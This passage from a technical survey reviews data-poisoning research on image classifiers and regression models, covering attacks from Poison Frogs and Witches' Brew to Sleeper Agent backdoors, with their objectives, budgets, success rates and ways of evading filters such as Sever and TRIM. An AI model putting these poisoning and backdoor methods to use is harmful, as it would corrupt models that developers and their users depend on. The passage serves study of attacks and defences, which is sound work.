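In the same test, Gradient Cancelling lowered accuracy by less than one point, although Lu and colleagues reported a loss of 13.7 points on the same dataset with slightly more poison. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the gap to their requirement that every poison be a valid image. The main experiments on Gradient Cancelling allowed colour values outside the range of 0 to 255. Such poisons can have a stronger effect on the model's parameters, but nobody could post them online as ordinary images.

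Lu and colleagues had tested this restriction themselves, though only on MNIST, by forcing every pixel back into the range of the clean data. They also tried Sever, a filter that removes the examples whose gradients stand out most. With 3% poison, the models lost the following numbers of percentage points:

| MNIST model | Any pixel values | Any values, after Sever | Valid pixel values | Valid values, after Sever |
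|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 22.8 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| Three-layer network | 6.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Convolutional network | 9.6 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

Restricting the poisons to valid pixels reduced the damage by roughly 40% to 50% here, while the gap on CIFAR-10 is more than 90%. The restriction may matter more for colour photographs, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two CIFAR-10 tests also differed in other ways. They used different training procedures, and the poisons replaced clean images in one test but were added to them in the other. Running Gradient Cancelling with valid pixels in its original CIFAR-10 set-up would show how much of the gap comes from the restriction. The comparison by Engstrom and colleagues is the relevant one for an attacker who posts pictures online, but it is a single test by the developers of the rival method.

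Poisons restricted to valid pixel values were weaker but harder to filter out. Sever removed only 14% of the damage they did to the linear classifier, compared with 44% when pixels could take any value. Even after filtering, the unrestricted poisons did more harm.

Lu and colleagues also tested Levine and Feizi's partition defence, which in one case lowered accuracy by far more than it reduced the damage from poisoning. With 0.8% poison, Gradient Cancelling lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 2.8 points. Splitting the training data into 3,000 parts reduced this loss to 1.5 points, but the split alone had lowered accuracy from 99% to 93%.

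### Fresh poisons at every training step

A network that is 78% accurate is still far better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten classes. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, reduced a network's accuracy to chance level, but they assumed a much more powerful attacker.

The starting point was distributed training, in which participants compute gradients and send them to a central server. A malicious participant can send any list of numbers in place of a real gradient, and earlier work had shown that this can ruin a network. An attacker who can only send data has less freedom, because each gradient must come from an image. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, far fewer than most networks have parameters, which means that many possible gradients don't correspond to any image.

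Bouaziz and colleagues search for images whose gradients come closest to a malicious one. To do this, they use gradient inversion, a privacy attack that reconstructs people's training images from their gradients. The most effective malicious gradient in their tests, Little Is Enough, takes the average clean gradient and shifts every component by a multiple of its standard deviation. The shifted gradient disrupts training but still resembles the other gradients.

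The attack was tested on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent. With poisons making up 1% of each batch, three of four runs diverged, even though every poison had valid pixel values. The attack also got past MultiKrum, a filter that averages only those gradients that lie close to their neighbours. With the filter set to withstand 10% poison and the attacker supplying 5%, about 91% of the poisons passed and accuracy dropped sharply. When the attacker simply tried to make training ascend the loss gradient instead of descending it, fewer than one poison in 1,000 passed.

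Networks trained with Adam, a common training method that rescales each update, resisted the attack much better. With 20% poison, their best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 62.1%, although reaching it took 22 passes through the data instead of four. When the attacker could send malicious gradients directly, 1% was enough to reduce Adam-trained networks to chance, so having to use actual images made the attack much weaker. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, needed more poison and lost less accuracy. The attack was also weaker when the poisons had to stay close to real pictures or when training stopped early.

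The 1% figure applies to an attacker who sees the network's current parameters at every training step and adds new poisons, computed for that step, to every batch. The attacker does not see the clean images in the batch but has similar ones. Attackers using Gradient Cancelling or metagradient descent instead finish their poisons before the victim starts training. Someone who posts pictures on a website cannot see the parameters or add to every batch, though a participant in a system that shares its parameters and keeps accepting data might be able to. Bouaziz and colleagues gave the attacker this access so that they could compare poisoned data with malicious gradients on equal terms.

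### Stealthy attacks on regression

Regression models predict a number, such as a price or an interest rate. A few extreme training points can do them great damage, but a defender can spot such points easily. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, therefore let the attacker trade damage for stealth by maximising

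s × damage − (1 − s) × risk of detection,

where s is between 0 and 1. Damage is the model's squared error on clean data. For a single poison, the risk is lowest when the point lies one standard deviation above or below the clean model's prediction, where the deviation measures the typical error on ordinary points. A poison there pulls the model but looks like ordinary noise.

The attacker makes up for the weaker effect by adding more poisons, up to 45% of the training data in these tests. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that such shares are realistic for sensor data, because many devices come from the same few suppliers and share security flaws.

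The experiments tested the attack on four datasets, including loan interest rates and household energy use. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. One defence was TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model on the points with the smallest errors. The others were Sever and Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors.

Stealthier attacks did less damage to an undefended model. But against the stealthiest attacks (s = 0.1), most of the defences made the model less accurate than having no defence. Against attacks designed without regard to stealth, some defences helped only when poison made up less than about 15% of the data. Results for small neural networks were much the same.

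These defences treat points with large errors or unusual gradients as suspect. Enough poison shifts the model so far that the clean points have the larger errors, and the defences remove those instead. In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poisons when they made up about 24% of the data, even though Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had given it the exact number of poisons.

Some of the harm may come from the defence settings in the main experiments. Defences that need a fixed removal rate rejected 40% of the data regardless of how much was poisoned, so when the share of poison was low, they had to discard many genuine points. A better estimate of that share would have reduced this loss, though a real defender seldom has one.

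Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that needs no such estimate. It fits a Bayesian linear model, which attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and rejects points that lie too far from the prediction relative to that uncertainty. Poisons that conflict with the clean data raise the uncertainty, which widens the range of accepted values, so BayesClean rejects fewer clean points. It outperformed most of the other defences when poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the data, and was competitive below that. However, the attacker did not include BayesClean's rejection rule in the optimisation, whereas Koh and colleagues did include the rules of their filters.

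### Unlearnable examples

Research on "unlearnable examples" also aims to lower accuracy, but the person altering the data is usually its owner, who wants to stop others from training a useful model on it. Lu and colleagues treat this as the special case in which the whole training set can be altered. The poisons then have no clean gradients to cancel, so the limits that come with a small poison budget no longer apply.

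The effect weakens when the training set also contains a lot of clean data. Lu and colleagues point out that one of the best-known methods lowered accuracy noticeably only when a large share of the data was altered. Success in altering nearly the whole dataset is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could do by altering 1% to 3% of it.

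## Experiments on changing one chosen prediction

Making a network misclassify one image takes a far smaller change to its parameters than ruining its overall accuracy. The threshold that limits Gradient Cancelling gives a rough idea of the difference. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, calculated it for networks whose parameters had moved just far enough to get one test image wrong. It averaged between 0.04% and 0.34% of the training set, depending on the classes involved. For the badly damaged networks of Lu and colleagues, the same ten-class formula gives a threshold of at least roughly a quarter as many poisons as clean examples.

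In these experiments, the attacker picks one ordinary test image, the target, and a wrong class for the network to assign it to. The attacker can't alter the target and usually uses clean-label poisons from that class. An attack normally counts as a success only if the trained network assigns the target to that exact class.

### Colliding with the target, then surrounding it

Feature collision, the method of Poison Frogs, works on a network's features, the list of numbers that its second-to-last layer produces for an image. The last layer separates the classes by drawing linear boundaries between these lists. Write f(x) for the features of image x, t for the target and b for an ordinary image from the attacker's class. The attacker looks for an image x that minimises

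‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term pulls the poison's features towards the target's. The second keeps the poison looking like b, so that an annotator gives it b's label. β sets the balance between the two terms. Training then moves the decision boundary until the model classifies the poison with b's label. The target has nearly the same features, so it usually gets that label too.

Shafahi and colleagues first tried to change one chosen prediction in a pretrained network, retraining only the last layer to tell dogs from fish. They ran 1,099 attacks, each with a different target and a single poison among about 1,800 training images, and every one succeeded. Accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. Koh and Liang's earlier attack, which used influence functions, succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Shafahi and colleagues' attacks always succeeded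 partly because the training set was small. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than there were training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison.

A single poison failed once all the layers could change, because training adjusted the early layers until the poison's features moved away from the target's and back among those of its own class. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisons, each with the target blended in at 30% opacity, and reached about 60% success. They still started from a pretrained network. Blending in the target also makes the term "clean-label" less accurate, since the target is noticeable in some of the poisons.

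Feature collision also may not carry over from one network to another, because two networks represent the same image differently. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, replaced the collision with a looser condition. Their attack, Convex Polytope, places several poisons around the target in feature space. On a number line with poisons at 1 and 5 and the target at 3, any cut-off that leaves both poisons on one side leaves the target there as well. Zhu and colleagues proved that, in general, the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features (with no negative weights) exactly when every linear classifier that gives all the poisons one label also gives it to the target. An attacker can meet this looser condition on many surrogates at once more easily than a collision, because the target may lie anywhere between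 the poisons.

Zhu and colleagues tested feature collision and Convex Polytope by retraining the last layer of eight victim networks on 500 images. Five of these were poisoned pictures of ships, meant to make the network classify one frog image as a ship. Feature collision never exceeded 50% success against any network, while Convex Polytope came close to 50% or exceeded it against most. When the victim trained all the layers, Convex Polytope almost never worked until Zhu and colleagues surrounded the target in the outputs of several layers at once.

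Convex Polytope stops improving the poisons once the target is just inside the region they enclose, so a slight difference between networks can put it outside again. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, made the plain average of the poisons' features match the target's, which puts the target in the centre. This also removes the search for how much weight to give each poison, the slowest part of the older attack. When the victim trained all the layers of a pretrained network, Bullseye Polytope's success rate was 26.75 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's, and it ran 12 times as fast.

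The attacker doesn't need the exact photograph to be misclassified. Aghakhani and colleagues computed poisons from five views of a car instead of one. This raised the success rate on other views by more than 16 percentage points, to about 50%, without adding poisons. But when the attacker's surrogates and the victim's pretrained network shared no training images, success fell to 20–25%, hardly better than Convex Polytope.

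### Unrolling a few steps of training

A network trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so the attacker has no fixed features to aim at. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) returned to the bilevel problem instead. The attack unrolls two training steps, measures the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and differentiates that loss with respect to the poisons' pixels. Muñoz-González and colleagues had unrolled 60 to 200 steps on deep networks. Huang and colleagues argue that the first few steps capture most of the gradient, while later ones add numerical error and fit the poisons too closely to one training run.

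Even with two steps, poisons computed on a single surrogate did not work on newly initialised networks. MetaPoison therefore averages the attacker's loss over 24 surrogates at different stages of training. After each change to the poisons, every surrogate trains for one more epoch (a full pass through the data), and those that have reached the last stage restart from random parameters. This favours poisons that work at any stage of training and from any starting point.

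With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded in 40% to 90% of from-scratch training runs, depending on the network and the classes. Feature collision never succeeded in the same test. On a pretrained network, about 25 poisoned images among 50,000 were enough for 100% success. In feature space, MetaPoison's poisoned images were not close to the target or even among the images of the target's class, so the attack must work differently from feature collision. Huang and colleagues could not fully explain how.

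The method can also achieve goals that feature collision can't. In one test, Huang and colleagues altered every bird image in the CIFAR-10 training set, 10% of the data, to make networks misclassify another bird image. A person might similarly alter their own photographs to avoid face recognition. All 20 networks misclassified the chosen bird, though any wrong label counted as success.

Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison takes as much computation as 8,893 epochs of ordinary training. Each of the 60 changes to the poisons takes about six epochs' worth of computation on each of the 24 surrogates, which comes to 8,640 epochs. Preparing the surrogates accounts for the rest, but their sum for that step is slightly too low, and the total should be 8,916. With a small network on CIFAR-10, the attack took Huang and colleagues about six GPU-hours. Geiping and colleagues estimated that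 it would take more than 500 GPU-days on ImageNet.

### Matching the target's gradient

Witches' Brew avoids unrolling altogether. It aligns the poisons' training gradient with the one that the mislabelled target would produce.

Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and g_p the sum of the poisons' training gradients. The attacker minimises

B = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖).

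The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. Ideally the gradients would be equal throughout training, but their sizes vary so much between stages that no set of poisons could achieve this. Geiping and colleagues therefore match only the direction. Matching size as well lowered the success rate on a ResNet-18 from 91% to 61%, though matching both worked better on very narrow networks.

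The attack uses a single network trained on clean data and never changes its parameters. It starts from small random changes to the poisons, adjusts the pixels to lower B, and pulls back any pixel that has moved by more than ε. Because the result depends on the starting point, the attack repeats this from several random starts and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest B. The restarts are practical because each step involves only the poisons and one network, whereas MetaPoison also has to process clean data and keep training its surrogates. Unlike feature collision, gradient matching takes the parameters of every layer into account.

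For example, suppose a network has two parameters, the target gradient is (3, 4), and a clean example's gradient is (4, −3). Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. A training step of size 0.1 on this example changes the parameters by (−0.4, 0.3), and the attacker's loss changes by about 3 × (−0.4) + 4 × 0.3 = 0.

The attacker then alters the example's pixels slightly, which changes its gradient to (4, 1). Its dot product with the target gradient is now 16, and the two gradients have lengths 4.12 and 5, so the cosine is 16/20.6 = 0.78 and B has fallen from 1 to 0.22. The same training step now changes the parameters by (−0.4, −0.1) and lowers the attacker's loss by about 1.6. Training on the mislabelled target itself would have lowered it by about 2.5, so the correctly labelled poison has nearly two-thirds of that effect.

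### The descent proposition

Geiping and colleagues also proved a condition under which ordinary training lowers the attacker's loss. Let g be the gradient of the victim's whole training loss, α the step size, and C a limit on how fast g_t can change as the parameters move. If

α C < β · cos(g_t, g) · ‖g_t‖ / ‖g‖

for some fixed β below 1, the step lowers the attacker's loss. (The main text of Witches' Brew has the ratio of lengths upside down, but the proof in its appendix has it this way round.)

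In the proof, the straight-line estimate of the drop in the attacker's loss is α(g_t · g), and curvature can offset this by at most α²C‖g‖². Halving the step halves the estimated drop but quarters the limit on the curvature effect, so a small enough step always lowers the attacker's loss if the cosine is positive. In the two-parameter example, if the poison were the only training example, a step of 0.1 would be guaranteed to lower the attacker's loss as long as C stayed below about 9.4.

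The second half of the proposition concerns the whole training run. If the cosine stays above some fixed positive number from a certain step onwards, g_t shrinks towards zero, so training approaches a point where small changes to the parameters no longer affect the attacker's loss. The loss falls along the way, but the proposition doesn't guarantee that it falls far enough to change the target's label.

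The attack's strongest assumption is that the gradients stay aligned throughout the victim's training. The attacker aligned them at one set of parameters, taken from a trained network. The victim's network starts from random parameters and passes through thousands of other settings, and the optimisation does nothing directly to keep the gradients aligned there, so the case that they stay aligned is empirical. Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 once on clean data and once on poisoned data, and tracked the average cosine between the target gradient and the training gradient. Early in training, the cosine was positive in both runs. It later turned negative on the clean data, which means that ordinary training was moving the network away from the attacker's label, but it stayed positive on the poisoned data.

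### Why 1% of the data can decide the outcome

A small share of poisons can turn the average alignment from negative to positive because the clean examples' gradients barely align with the target gradient. Most clean examples have little to do with the target, and their gradients shrink as the network learns to classify them. Suppose 99 clean examples have an average dot product of −0.1 with the target gradient. Training on them alone would slowly raise the attacker's loss. Adding the poison from the earlier example, with its dot product of 16, brings the total to 16 − 9.9 = 6.1, so the attacker's loss falls.

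According to Geiping and colleagues, whether the alignment is positive matters more than how large it is. Their networks trained on batches of 128 images, so with 1% poison an average batch contained 1.3 poisons, and more than a quarter of batches contained none. The poisons only need to push in the target's direction on average over many batches. Yang and colleagues similarly found that, during training, the gradients of the poisons that made the attack work moved away from those of their own class and towards the target's, while becoming very different from one another.

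The 1% figure also makes the attack sound easier than it is. Witches' Brew takes all its poisons from one class, and 1% of CIFAR-10 is 10% of a class. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so each class holds about 0.1% of the images, and poisoning 0.05% of the dataset means altering roughly half of a class. Someone who controls a few web pages would struggle to do that unless the class is rare or most of its images come from the same source.

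### Measured success

Geiping and colleagues compared four attacks on CIFAR-10, allowing each to alter 1% of the training images. Each result covers ten targets, with eight victim networks trained from scratch for each target.

| Attack | Small convolutional network (ε = 32) | ResNet-18 (ε = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope objective | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Poison Frogs objective | 52.5% | 1.25% |
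| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |

The feature-based objectives worked fairly well on the shallow network but had almost no effect on the deeper one. Geiping and colleagues ran them in their own framework, with the same optimiser and a single surrogate, so this part of the table isolates the effect of the objective. The comparison with MetaPoison is less controlled. Geiping and colleagues ran its original code, which Huang and colleagues had designed for ε = 8 plus a slight recolouring of the image. MetaPoison did worse at ε = 32 on the small network, so the table gives its result at ε = 16. Huang and all four co-authors also worked on Witches' Brew and had no obvious reason to handicap their earlier attack, but better settings for MetaPoison might narrow the gap.

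On ImageNet, gradient matching with a budget of 0.05% and ε = 8 made a newly trained ResNet-18 misclassify eight of ten targets (80%). Each target was tested with only one training run, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Computing the poisons took less than four GPU-hours and needed only a publicly available pretrained network.

The attack can also work when many of the poisons are missing. In five ImageNet tests, Geiping and colleagues randomly removed half of the victim's training data, clean and poisoned alike, and all five attacks still succeeded. When they removed 70%, three of the five succeeded. Five tests are too few to give reliable success rates, but the results suggest that the attack can work even if a developer's scraper doesn't collect everything the attacker posts.

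Feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching are still standard test attacks. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) use these three in *SAGE* for poisoning without a trigger. The attacks also differ in ways that matter for filters. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) point out in *Have You Poisoned My Data?* that collision and polytope poisons generally have unusual features for their class, while gradient-matching poisons do not always have them.

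### Data augmentation

Developers usually augment their training images, which means that the program shifts, crops or mirrors each picture at random every time the network trains on it. Geiping and colleagues tested what this does to gradient matching on a ResNet-18, with a 1% budget and ε = 16:

| Does the victim augment? | Does the attacker augment? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% |
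| Yes | No | 32.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 91.25% |

Without augmentation, the network trains on the exact pictures that the attacker optimised. The alignment depends on a faint pattern spread over the pixels, and moving or mirroring a picture changes the gradient that this pattern produces. When only the victim augments, the attacker has therefore not checked most of the gradients that the poisons produce during training.

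The attacker can include augmentation in the optimisation. At every step, the attack applies random shifts, crops and flips to the poisons, calculates B for the transformed pictures, and backpropagates through the transformations to the original pixels. The optimisation soon replaces a pattern that aligns the gradients in only one position with one that works in many. With ten targets, the standard errors are large (about 12 points for the 32.5% result and 6 for the 91.25% result), but the 58.75-point gap between the results is much larger.

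An attacker can also gain some robustness to the victim's augmentation by using more surrogates. With eight surrogates and no augmentation by the attacker, success was 78.75%. Geiping and colleagues report that the victim did not augment in this run either, but that is probably a misprint, since a single surrogate reached 100% under those conditions. If so, the result would help explain why Huang and colleagues saw only modest losses when their victims augmented, even though they computed the poisons without augmentation. Their method, MetaPoison, averages over 24 surrogates.

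Augmentation blocks two-thirds of attempts with the simpler attack, but fewer than one in ten when the attacker expects it. A developer who tested it only against the simpler attack would therefore overestimate its protection. Koh and colleagues had found the same pattern with filters for linear classifiers.

### Easy and hard targets

Success rates vary widely between targets, so an average can be misleading. Xu and colleagues used gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and trained eight networks per attack. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the 900 attacks worked on all eight networks and 17% worked on three or fewer.

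An attack's success on a given image is partly predictable beforehand. Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each test image was labeled correctly during training. They then attacked the 50 images in each class with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. Among planes, the attack succeeded on 47% of the high-scoring images and 94% of the low-scoring ones. Shafahi and colleagues had earlier found a smaller effect with feature collision, which worked on 70% of the planes that were hardest for the network to classify and 53% of randomly chosen ones.

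Part of the difference arises because networks often mislabel some images even without poisoning. Networks trained on clean data labeled one picture of a car correctly only 2.75% of the time, and attacks on it succeeded 98.6% of the time. The experiment covered 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label, and in 1,135 of them a clean network already gave the attacker's label. Xu and colleagues removed these from a later comparison between labels, but the 94% figure may include some of them.

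The difference in attack success between high-scoring and low-scoring images can be small when the poisoning budget is large. For dogs, which are easy to attack, success at a 1% budget was 96% on high-scoring images and 99% on low-scoring ones. At a 0.1% budget, the rates were 26% and 66%. Results at 1% may therefore be a poor guide to how well an attack works with only a few dozen poisons.

The score predicts success best at its extremes. Among 200 planes chosen at random, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. It also did not predict success consistently on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes and 500 training images in each. Researchers could use the score to build a harder test set for CIFAR-10, but it is too unreliable for developers to identify individual images at risk.

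Success also drops when an attacker wants several wrong predictions at once. In one set of tests by Geiping and colleagues, gradient matching with a 1% budget succeeded on 90% of single targets, but on only 65% when the same poisons had two targets and 36% when they had four. With sixteen targets and a 4% budget, it succeeded on 18%. Each target has its own gradient, and the same poisons are unlikely to match several gradients when the target images are unrelated.

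## Experiments on planting backdoors in image classifiers

Optimised poisons can plant a backdoor that works on images the attacker has never seen, although early versions needed favourable conditions. In most of the experiments, the attacker picks a source class, a target class and a trigger, such as a small coloured patch. If the source class is dogs and the target class is cats, the poisoned network should recognise dogs as usual but classify any dog with the patch as a cat. Researchers call this a one-to-one attack. In an all-to-one attack, the trigger has to work on images of every class.

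A backdoor is harder to plant than a single wrong prediction because the attacker can't compute the poisons using the images the backdoor will later be used on. The network's response to the patch has to carry over to new dogs, new backgrounds and often new patch positions. Meanwhile, the clean dog pictures train the network to recognise dogs by the rest of the image. Witches' Brew had already had trouble with several targets at once, but a backdoor has an advantage over unrelated targets because all the triggered images contain the same patch.

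### Making the picture harder to learn than the patch

Because a patch alone rarely worked on correctly labeled pictures, Turner and colleagues made the content of the pictures slightly harder to recognise. One of their methods used a generative network to blend each picture towards another class. The other worked better and used gradients. Starting from a picture of a bird, the attacker looks for a nearby picture x′ that maximises

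ℓ(x′, "bird", θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ 300,

where θ belongs to a separately trained network. The attacker then pastes the patch on x′ and keeps the label "bird". The bound applies to the picture as a whole. If the attacker spread the change evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each would move by a little over 5. A person still sees a bird, but a network in training finds the patch an easier clue.

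With 75 such poisons, or 1.5% of one class, the attack succeeded on more than half of the test images for half of the classes. Turner and colleagues also found that late in training, the network's loss was low on the poisons but high on the same pictures without the patch, so the network had not learned the pictures' content.

Adding a little random noise to the pictures helped the attack, but adding a lot made it fail. Turner and colleagues suggest that a network that sees the patch only on meaningless pictures learns a weak association between the patch and the label, which the clear features of an ordinary test image easily override.

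A black-and-white patch on 75 birds is easy to notice. A fainter patch, which changed pixel values by only 16, needed about 300 poisons. Random cropping and flipping made a patch in one corner almost useless, but a patch copied into all four corners worked better with this augmentation than without it. The attacker can also use a faint patch in training and a fully visible one at test time. Wherever the faint patch succeeded more than 20% of the time, the visible one raised success to almost 100%.

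### Leaving the trigger out of the training data

In Turner's attack, the optimisation only prepares the picture, and every poison still carries the trigger. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed the trigger from the training data by adapting feature collision. One of their attacks aimed to make a network classify unicycles as partridges. Let t be a picture of a partridge and s a picture of a unicycle with the patch on it. The attacker looks for a poison z that minimises

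‖f(z) − f(s)‖²,

while no pixel of z differs from t by more than ε. The result looks like a partridge to a person, but its features resemble those of a patched unicycle.

A single poison of this kind would probably work only for one unicycle with the patch in one place, so the attack computes 100 poisons together. At every step it draws new source pictures, pastes the patch on them at random positions, and pairs each with a poison that is close to it in feature space. It then moves each poison slightly towards the picture it is paired with. After thousands of steps, the poisons represent patched unicycles in general.

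Saha and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an older pretrained image network, by retraining its last layer to separate two ImageNet classes. They added 100 poisons to 800 clean pictures of the attacker's class. The patch covered less than 2% of the image. Averaged over ten pairs of classes, accuracy on patched source pictures was 98.7% for clean networks and 43.7% for poisoned ones, while the poisoned networks still classified 98.2% of clean pictures correctly. With the same number of poisons, the BadNets method, which uses a visible patch and wrong labels, lowered accuracy on patched pictures to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack in this test.

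The setup strongly favored the attacker, though, because the victim used the same network on which the attacker had computed the features and retrained only its last layer. In a version of the attack aimed at an earlier layer, accuracy on patched pictures was 50% when the victim retrained one layer and 65% when the victim retrained three.

Saha and colleagues also tested the attack on a task with 20 classes. It succeeded on 69% of patched pictures from one chosen source class, but on only 31% when the trigger had to work on every class. They think patched pictures from many classes vary too much for a small set of poisons to represent them all.

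### How Sleeper Agent works

Sleeper Agent, the attack of Souri and colleagues, also keeps the trigger out of the training data, but it works on networks trained from scratch. It replaces feature collision with gradient matching. For the dog-to-cat example, the attacker's loss is an average over K training pictures of dogs,

L_adv(θ) = (1/K) Σ ℓ(sᵢ + p, "cat", θ),

where sᵢ + p is the i-th dog with the patch p pasted on it. The attack takes pictures of cats and alters their pixels to lower the same quantity B as in Witches' Brew, with the gradient of L_adv in place of the gradient for a single target. The patched dogs appear only in the attacker's calculation.

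Averaging gradients can help because it can cancel what is particular to each image and keep what the images share. Suppose two images of dogs with the patch have the gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4), where the first number comes from the patch and the second from the particular dog. Their average is (3, 0), which keeps only the patch's part. Training on a poison whose gradient points along (3, 0) lowers the attacker's loss on both images, and probably on an image of a third dog with the same patch. Real gradients don't divide this neatly, and those of unrelated targets may have no shared part.

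### What each addition contributes

Gradient matching against the averaged loss produced only a weak backdoor by itself. Souri and colleagues tested three additions on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, 500 poisons and ε = 16:

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Patch always in the bottom right corner | 19.25% |
| Patch at random positions | 33.95% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59.42% |
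| Random positions and selection | 63.49% |
| Random positions, retraining and selection | 85.27% |

Random placement probably helps because it varies what lies under and around the patch, so the averaged gradient depends less on any one part of the picture.

Selection means choosing which cat pictures to alter, and the attacker chooses those with the largest training gradients. A picture that the network already classifies with near certainty has a gradient close to zero, and slight changes to its pixels may not increase that gradient much. Pictures with large gradients already have more influence on training, so the attacker only has to redirect it.

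The attacker retrains the surrogate because it starts out trained on clean data, whereas the victim's network will train on the poisons. Poisons fitted closely to the clean surrogate may therefore fail on the victim's network. In the standard version, the attacker makes 250 small changes to the poisons and retrains the surrogate on the current set after every 50, four times in all. With only two retrainings, the full attack succeeded 70.66% of the time. Eight gave 86.48%, an improvement over four that hardly justifies the extra computation.

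Retraining alone adds about 25 percentage points to the version with random placement, and selection alone adds about 30. Together they add 51, close to the sum, so they seem to correct different weaknesses. Each figure is uncertain by about 5 or 6 points, which is too much to tell which helps more.

Souri and colleagues also tracked the cosine similarity between the poisons' gradient and the attacker's gradient while the victim's network trained. The similarity was much higher with the full attack than without retraining and selection. This suggests that the alignment persists in the victim's network, as the proof behind gradient matching assumes.

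### Results by budget, perturbation bound and dataset

Success depends strongly on both the number of poisons and how much each may change. These results are for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18:

| Poisoned images | ε | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 24.71% |
| 100 | 16 | 49.76% |
| 250 | 16 | 72.48% |
| 500 | 16 | 85.27% |
| 500 | 12 | 63.31% |
| 500 | 8 | 37.32% |

Halving the perturbation bound weakens the attack far more than halving the number of poisons. This matters because changes of up to 16 may be visible to someone who looks closely. The bound applies only to the poisons. At test time, the attacker pastes a fully visible patch over 6.25% of a CIFAR-10 image.

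The victim can hardly detect the attack by checking accuracy on clean images. That accuracy was 92.16% with 500 poisons, compared with 92.31% for clean networks, and it fell by less than one percentage point on clean images of the source class.

All 500 poisons come from one class, so the attacker alters a tenth of that class. Souri and colleagues also let the attacker choose high-gradient images from any class. Success fell to 41.90% with 500 poisons and rose to 66.51% with 1,500. An attacker who can alter images across the whole dataset, but only a few in each class, would therefore need many more poisons.

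On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.05% and ε = 16, Sleeper Agent succeeded on 44% of patched source images. Random guessing would give the attacker's label about 0.1% of the time. Without retraining, the success rate fell by half, to 22%. The full attack with half as many poisons succeeded 27% of the time. The poisoned network's accuracy on clean images was 67.84%, about two percentage points below a clean network's. The poisons may have little to do with that gap, because the clean figure seems to come from a ready-made network with a different training schedule.

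Souri and colleagues compared Sleeper Agent with the two earlier attacks on three kinds of network trained from scratch, using the same class pairs, a 1% budget and ε = 16. Sleeper Agent averaged 80.47%, Saha's attack 4.09% and Turner's 3.66%. For Saha's attack, this confirms that feature collision depends on a known, mostly frozen network. The result for Turner's attack is less informative because the original attack has no per-pixel limit, and Souri and colleagues had to fade its changes to stay within ε. Turner's own networks, also trained from scratch, did learn the backdoor, even from a faint patch when there were enough poisons.

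### Large differences between pairs of classes

Success rates vary widely between attacks. In one test, Souri and colleagues ran 24 attacks, each with a random pair of classes and a different random patch. The mean success rate was 82.05%, with a standard error of 5.80 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points between runs. They also report that most attacks with the standard settings exceeded 95%, so a minority of much less successful attacks pulls the average down.

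Souri and colleagues attribute much of this to the choice of classes. In some classes, the object fills so much of the picture that it still dominates even with the patch. Random patches performed about as well as the standard one, so the patch's design probably matters less. An attacker targeting one particular pair can't assume an 85% chance of fooling the network on each image, and a retest on a single pair is weak evidence of the average.

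Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman provide a better check. While studying which poisons make the attack succeed, they generated 20 new Sleeper Agent datasets with different class pairs and trained networks on them for 200 epochs, compared with 80 in the original experiments. The attack succeeded 78.54% of the time. A group other than the attack's developers has therefore reproduced the main result, at least at ε = 16.

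### Optimising the trigger

Turner, Saha and Souri all let the attacker choose an arbitrary trigger and then optimise the training images. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, optimise the trigger itself. Their attacker has pictures of the class that the trigger should produce, say birds, and looks for one pattern δ that minimises

Σ ℓ(x + δ, "bird", θ)

over those pictures, with no value in δ larger than 16. In other words, the pattern makes birds look even more like birds to a surrogate network. The attacker adds the same pattern to a few bird pictures and leaves their labels alone. At test time, the attacker adds it to a picture of something else, usually at three times the strength.

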